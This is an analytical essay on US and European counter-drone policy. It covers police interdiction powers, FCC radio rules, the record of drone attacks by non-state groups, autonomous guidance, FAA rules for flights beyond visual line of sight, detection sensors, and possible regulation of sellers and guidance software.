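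The legal basis is also a poor fit. The FCC's power comes from approving equipment that emits radio waves, but an attacker using onboard vision can do without a transmitter. The agency's rules do cover electronics that emit radio noise unintentionally, so a drone without a transmitter is not entirely exempt. But a Jetson bought for a robot is not a drone part when it is sold, so a rule about drone parts does not cover it.

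The limits were prompted by concerns about spying and dependence on Chinese suppliers, and they do more about those concerns than about home-made weapons. The ban addresses a real problem for an American police force whose drones send pictures through a foreign company's software.

### Police powers and the radio link

Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies could legally stop a drone in flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that local police risked breaking wiretap law by reading a drone's signals, communications law by jamming them, and the law against destroying aircraft by shooting the drone down.

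The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, gives state and local police and prison officers relief from those laws if they complete federal training. A July 2026 rule requires a free online course for officers who detect drones and a two-week course, run by the FBI in Alabama, for those who disable, seize or destroy them. The officer must judge that a threat is credible before acting, and the agency must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within five minutes of switching a system on.

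By 1 July 2026 the FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so about one in 390 had an officer trained there. Twenty-nine governors had asked for more training, according to *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026). The powers expire at the end of 2031, according to an FCC order (2026).

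Much of the effort has gone into radio. The FCC gave trained agencies 180 days of temporary permission to use approved systems, and set aside 18 parts of its rules as far as necessary. The permission expires at the end of December 2026 unless the FCC renews it. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC to reconsider. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA wants police to coordinate with affected phone networks before jamming, and the FCC to start with a monitored pilot programme.

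CTIA has an interest in protecting wireless licences, but its argument against jamming is stronger when the drone has no radio. Jamming a piloted drone may disrupt nearby phones, but it can also stop an attack. If the drone receives no signals, jamming disrupts the phones without stopping it. Officers who cannot tell which kind they face will probably jam it anyway. For now that is reasonable, since nearly every hostile drone on record outside state forces has had a pilot.

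European Union members share aviation rules, but policing is national. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 to let the federal police shoot down or jam drones. A drone could cross a border in minutes and meet a police force with different powers and equipment.

### The record outside state forces

Armed groups have attacked with drones for about a decade. Don Rassler of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center estimated that Islamic State carried out between 60 and 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria at its peak in 2017. Its fighters mostly used small camera drones, which a pilot hovered over the target to drop a grenade-sized bomb.

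Mexico's army counted 605 attacks with explosive drones from 2020 to mid-August 2023, mostly by drug cartels. There were 5 in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first seven and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose from about 19 in 2022 to about 35 in 2023. In Colombia, officials said a drone brought down a police helicopter in August 2025, in an attack that killed 13 officers.

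The counts do not include how each drone was controlled, so the exact number of piloted attacks is not available. But the great majority of the weapons that investigators and reporters describe are piloted.

The main exceptions come from groups backed by a state. In January 2024 an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan with an Iranian-designed drone that flew to a fixed position. US prosecutors later traced its navigation unit to an Iranian company. Newsweek cites an Associated Press count of more than 115 drone or missile strikes that damaged 26 sites with US equipment by August 2026, all claimed by Iran or militias it backs. The count combines drones with missiles and Iran's strikes with those of its militias, so it provides little evidence of what a group can do alone.

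There appears to be no confirmed case of a non-state group using onboard recognition to find or follow a target. Cases could have been missed, because few police forces publish what they find in wreckage, and a cartel drone with a tracking module would look much like one without. Even at Zaporizhzhia, the evidence depended on readable computers from a series of drones. Still, if such modules had become common among these groups, somebody would probably have recovered one and reported it.

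### Is the pilot the hard part?

People who expect the technology to spread argue that it reduces the need for trained pilots. Ukraine's basic FPV course takes five weeks, while soldiers learn to use a guidance module in a day or less. If software does the difficult part of the flying, a group can launch more drones with fewer trained people. With full autonomy, police also have no pilot within radio range to find. In *The White House drone plot is a warning law enforcement can't ignore*, a column prompted by a plot around a martial-arts event in June 2026, Goldenberg (2026) argues that hostile drones are becoming more sophisticated while police lag in training and detection.

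Some evidence suggests that FPV flying skill is scarce. In 2025 several news outlets reported that Ukraine's security service was investigating whether members of Latin American criminal groups had joined the country's foreign volunteers to learn to fly FPV drones. A group would be unlikely to send people to a war to learn something they could easily learn at home.

The opposing view is that explosives and access to the target are harder to get than a pilot. In November 2024 the FBI arrested Skyler Philippi, a Tennessee man accused of planning to fly a bomb into an electricity substation in Nashville. Philippi had a drone, but the explosives came from undercover agents, who made sure they could not go off. Even with military supplies and training, Jajcay's team had charges fail in about 10 percent of sorties.

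One arrest is a biased sample, because somebody who asks strangers for explosives is easier to catch than somebody who already has them. But this view fits where drone attacks happen. They are common in wars and in parts of Mexico where cartels can get military-grade munitions, and very rare in rich countries where millions of people own drones.

Even on the second view, better guidance adds to the danger, because the chances at each step multiply. Suppose that one would-be attacker in 20 obtains a working charge, and that half of those fly it to the target. Then 2.5 percent succeed. Perfect guidance would double that to 5 percent. Doubling the share who obtain a charge would have the same effect, but that share could rise further. If it reached one in 2, the success rate would be 10 times as high.

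Not every attack requires FPV skill. An ordinary camera drone holds its position by itself, so Islamic State could bomb with shop-bought drones that had no onboard recognition. Recognition software therefore adds little at an unguarded site and most at a site with jammers, which the new American powers will make more common. Police should still have jammers because almost every drone they meet will use a radio link, but a site that relies only on jammers will become less protected as the modules spread.

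### What strict rules would cost everyone else

Onboard vision is also a safety feature because it can help a civilian drone that loses its link over a town find a clear spot to land. A ban on drones that fly without a link would remove this safeguard.

The FAA, by contrast, has proposed a rule, Part 108, to make flights beyond the operator's sight routine. The law required a final version by 7 December 2026, and the rule was still under review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for CSIS, Badgi (2026) says the rule could transform emergency response, inspection and logistics if the FAA gets the safety design right.

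Each of these uses would feel a strict rule differently:

- Inspectors fly under bridges and along power lines, where steel and concrete can block satellite and radio signals. Butler and colleagues count 5.5 million miles of power lines in the United States that drones could check continuously instead of over cycles of several years.
- Delivery companies need one person to oversee many aircraft. A rule that demanded a pilot with a live link to each drone would end most of the savings.
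- Farmers depend on foreign machines and on spraying equipment, so the import limits hit them first. Butler and colleagues imagine a cooperative that monitors its crops by drone and uses 30 percent less water, though this is a scenario and not a measured result.
- Rescue teams use thermal cameras to find people at night, often in mountains with no signal.

Safety objections to Part 108 are mainly about collisions with crewed aircraft and have little to do with weapons. The proposal would sometimes require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. The FAA reopened the comment period on that point in January, and government auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions. Daleo (2026) contrasts the rule's commercial promise with these fears in *The Great Drone Debate*.

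For police, the larger effect may be that a drone with no operator in sight, which is suspicious today, comes to look normal. Butler and colleagues cite an FAA projection of 2.6 million commercial drones by 2035, three times the present number. If most of them fly themselves, an attacker's drone will stand out much less.

### Sensors that need no signal

American law already lets anyone use sensors that can detect a drone emitting no radio signal. The July 2026 rule, as quoted by Crenshaw and Roberti, lists camera, infrared, acoustic and radar systems among those that need no special authority. Under *Authorized technologies* in the Code of Federal Regulations, police may also keep using any equipment that was lawful before the act, even if it is not on the federal lists.

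The Chamber of Commerce also asks the government to confirm that companies may use receivers that pick up a drone's radio traffic without reading private communications. The request is fair because these receivers detect most of today's intruding drones, though not those that emit no radio signals.

Federal funding may have the same effect. The SAFER SKIES Act lets police use money from two federal grant programmes to buy approved counter-drone technology. If "approved" means on the federal lists, a police force might find it easier to get a grant for a jammer than for a set of microphones, though Congress could fix that with a one-sentence amendment.

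Remote ID is more useful alongside sensors such as radar, because it lets guards rule out drones that identify themselves. Suppose radar at a power station picks up 1,000 drones a year and 95 percent of them broadcast properly. Without Remote ID, guards would have nearly three unknown drones a day to worry about. With it, they would have 50 a year, or about one a week. Remote ID would not identify an attacker, but it would let guards focus on the drones that do not broadcast.

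### Protecting the site

Congress told the FAA in 2016 to let owners of sites such as refineries apply for drone restrictions and set a deadline of January 2017, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The FAA published its proposal in May 2026, more than nine years late, and then extended the comment period (FAA, 2026).

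Under the proposal, an owner would have to show that a restriction is necessary. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, approved operators could still cross the area if they notified the owner, broadcast Remote ID and took the shortest practicable time. Owners would need equipment to receive Remote ID. DroneXL (2026) notes that they would get no power to jam or capture drones.

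A restricted zone around a site will not stop an attacker, but it lets guards treat any drone that enters without notice as breaking the rules, without guessing what its operator intends. Requiring sites to receive Remote ID is too narrow for that purpose. The FAA could ask the most important sites to have at least one sensor that can detect a drone that sends no radio signal.

Even if every police agency had a federally certified team, the team would not arrive in the minute or two between an alarm and an impact, so the site needs its own nets or screens. These are expensive for a football stadium but affordable for a transformer, which does not move and has no spectators.

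### Sellers and software publishers

A draft order on the FCC's agenda for 22 July 2026 would make online marketplaces responsible for unapproved equipment that others sell on their sites, and would require them to show each product's FCC number. Enforcement so far has been light. On 10 July the FCC proposed fining eight companies roughly $25,000 each for not answering its questions.

Sales checks work best against buyers who need large quantities. An army that needs hundreds of boards a month has to place orders that a careful seller might notice. A lone attacker needs only one drone and one computer, and many students buy the same things. For small attackers, checks on explosives make more sense, and they apply however the drone navigates. Since 2021, EU law has restricted the sale of chemicals that people can turn into explosives, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24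 hours.

Any law that puts duties on software publishers would have to specify which software it covers. General detectors like the YOLO family are also used to count fruit and dead fish, so requiring a licence for them would burden thousands of harmless projects. Tracking software is nearly as common, because consumer drones use it to film cyclists. Unlike a camera drone, which keeps its distance, a weapon flies the last few metres to its target. A narrow rule could cover software that steers an aircraft into a ground object, and require its publishers to check who their customers are. Few civilian products steer aircraft this way, although drones that land on moving vehicles come close enough to need an exemption.

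Firearms rules provide a precedent. Since 2020 the United States has required a licence to publish certain ready-to-use files for making gun parts on the internet, where foreigners could download them. Those files are still available, and a legal duty on guidance software would not eliminate it either. Copies would stay in circulation, foreign publishers could ignore the duty, and American courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech.

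A publisher can withhold support. The Ukrainian units that gave up on badly set-up guidance kits in 2024 had the hardware, the software and the chance to practise in combat. A group working from an unsupported copy would probably have at least as much trouble, at least until the software becomes easy enough to use without support.
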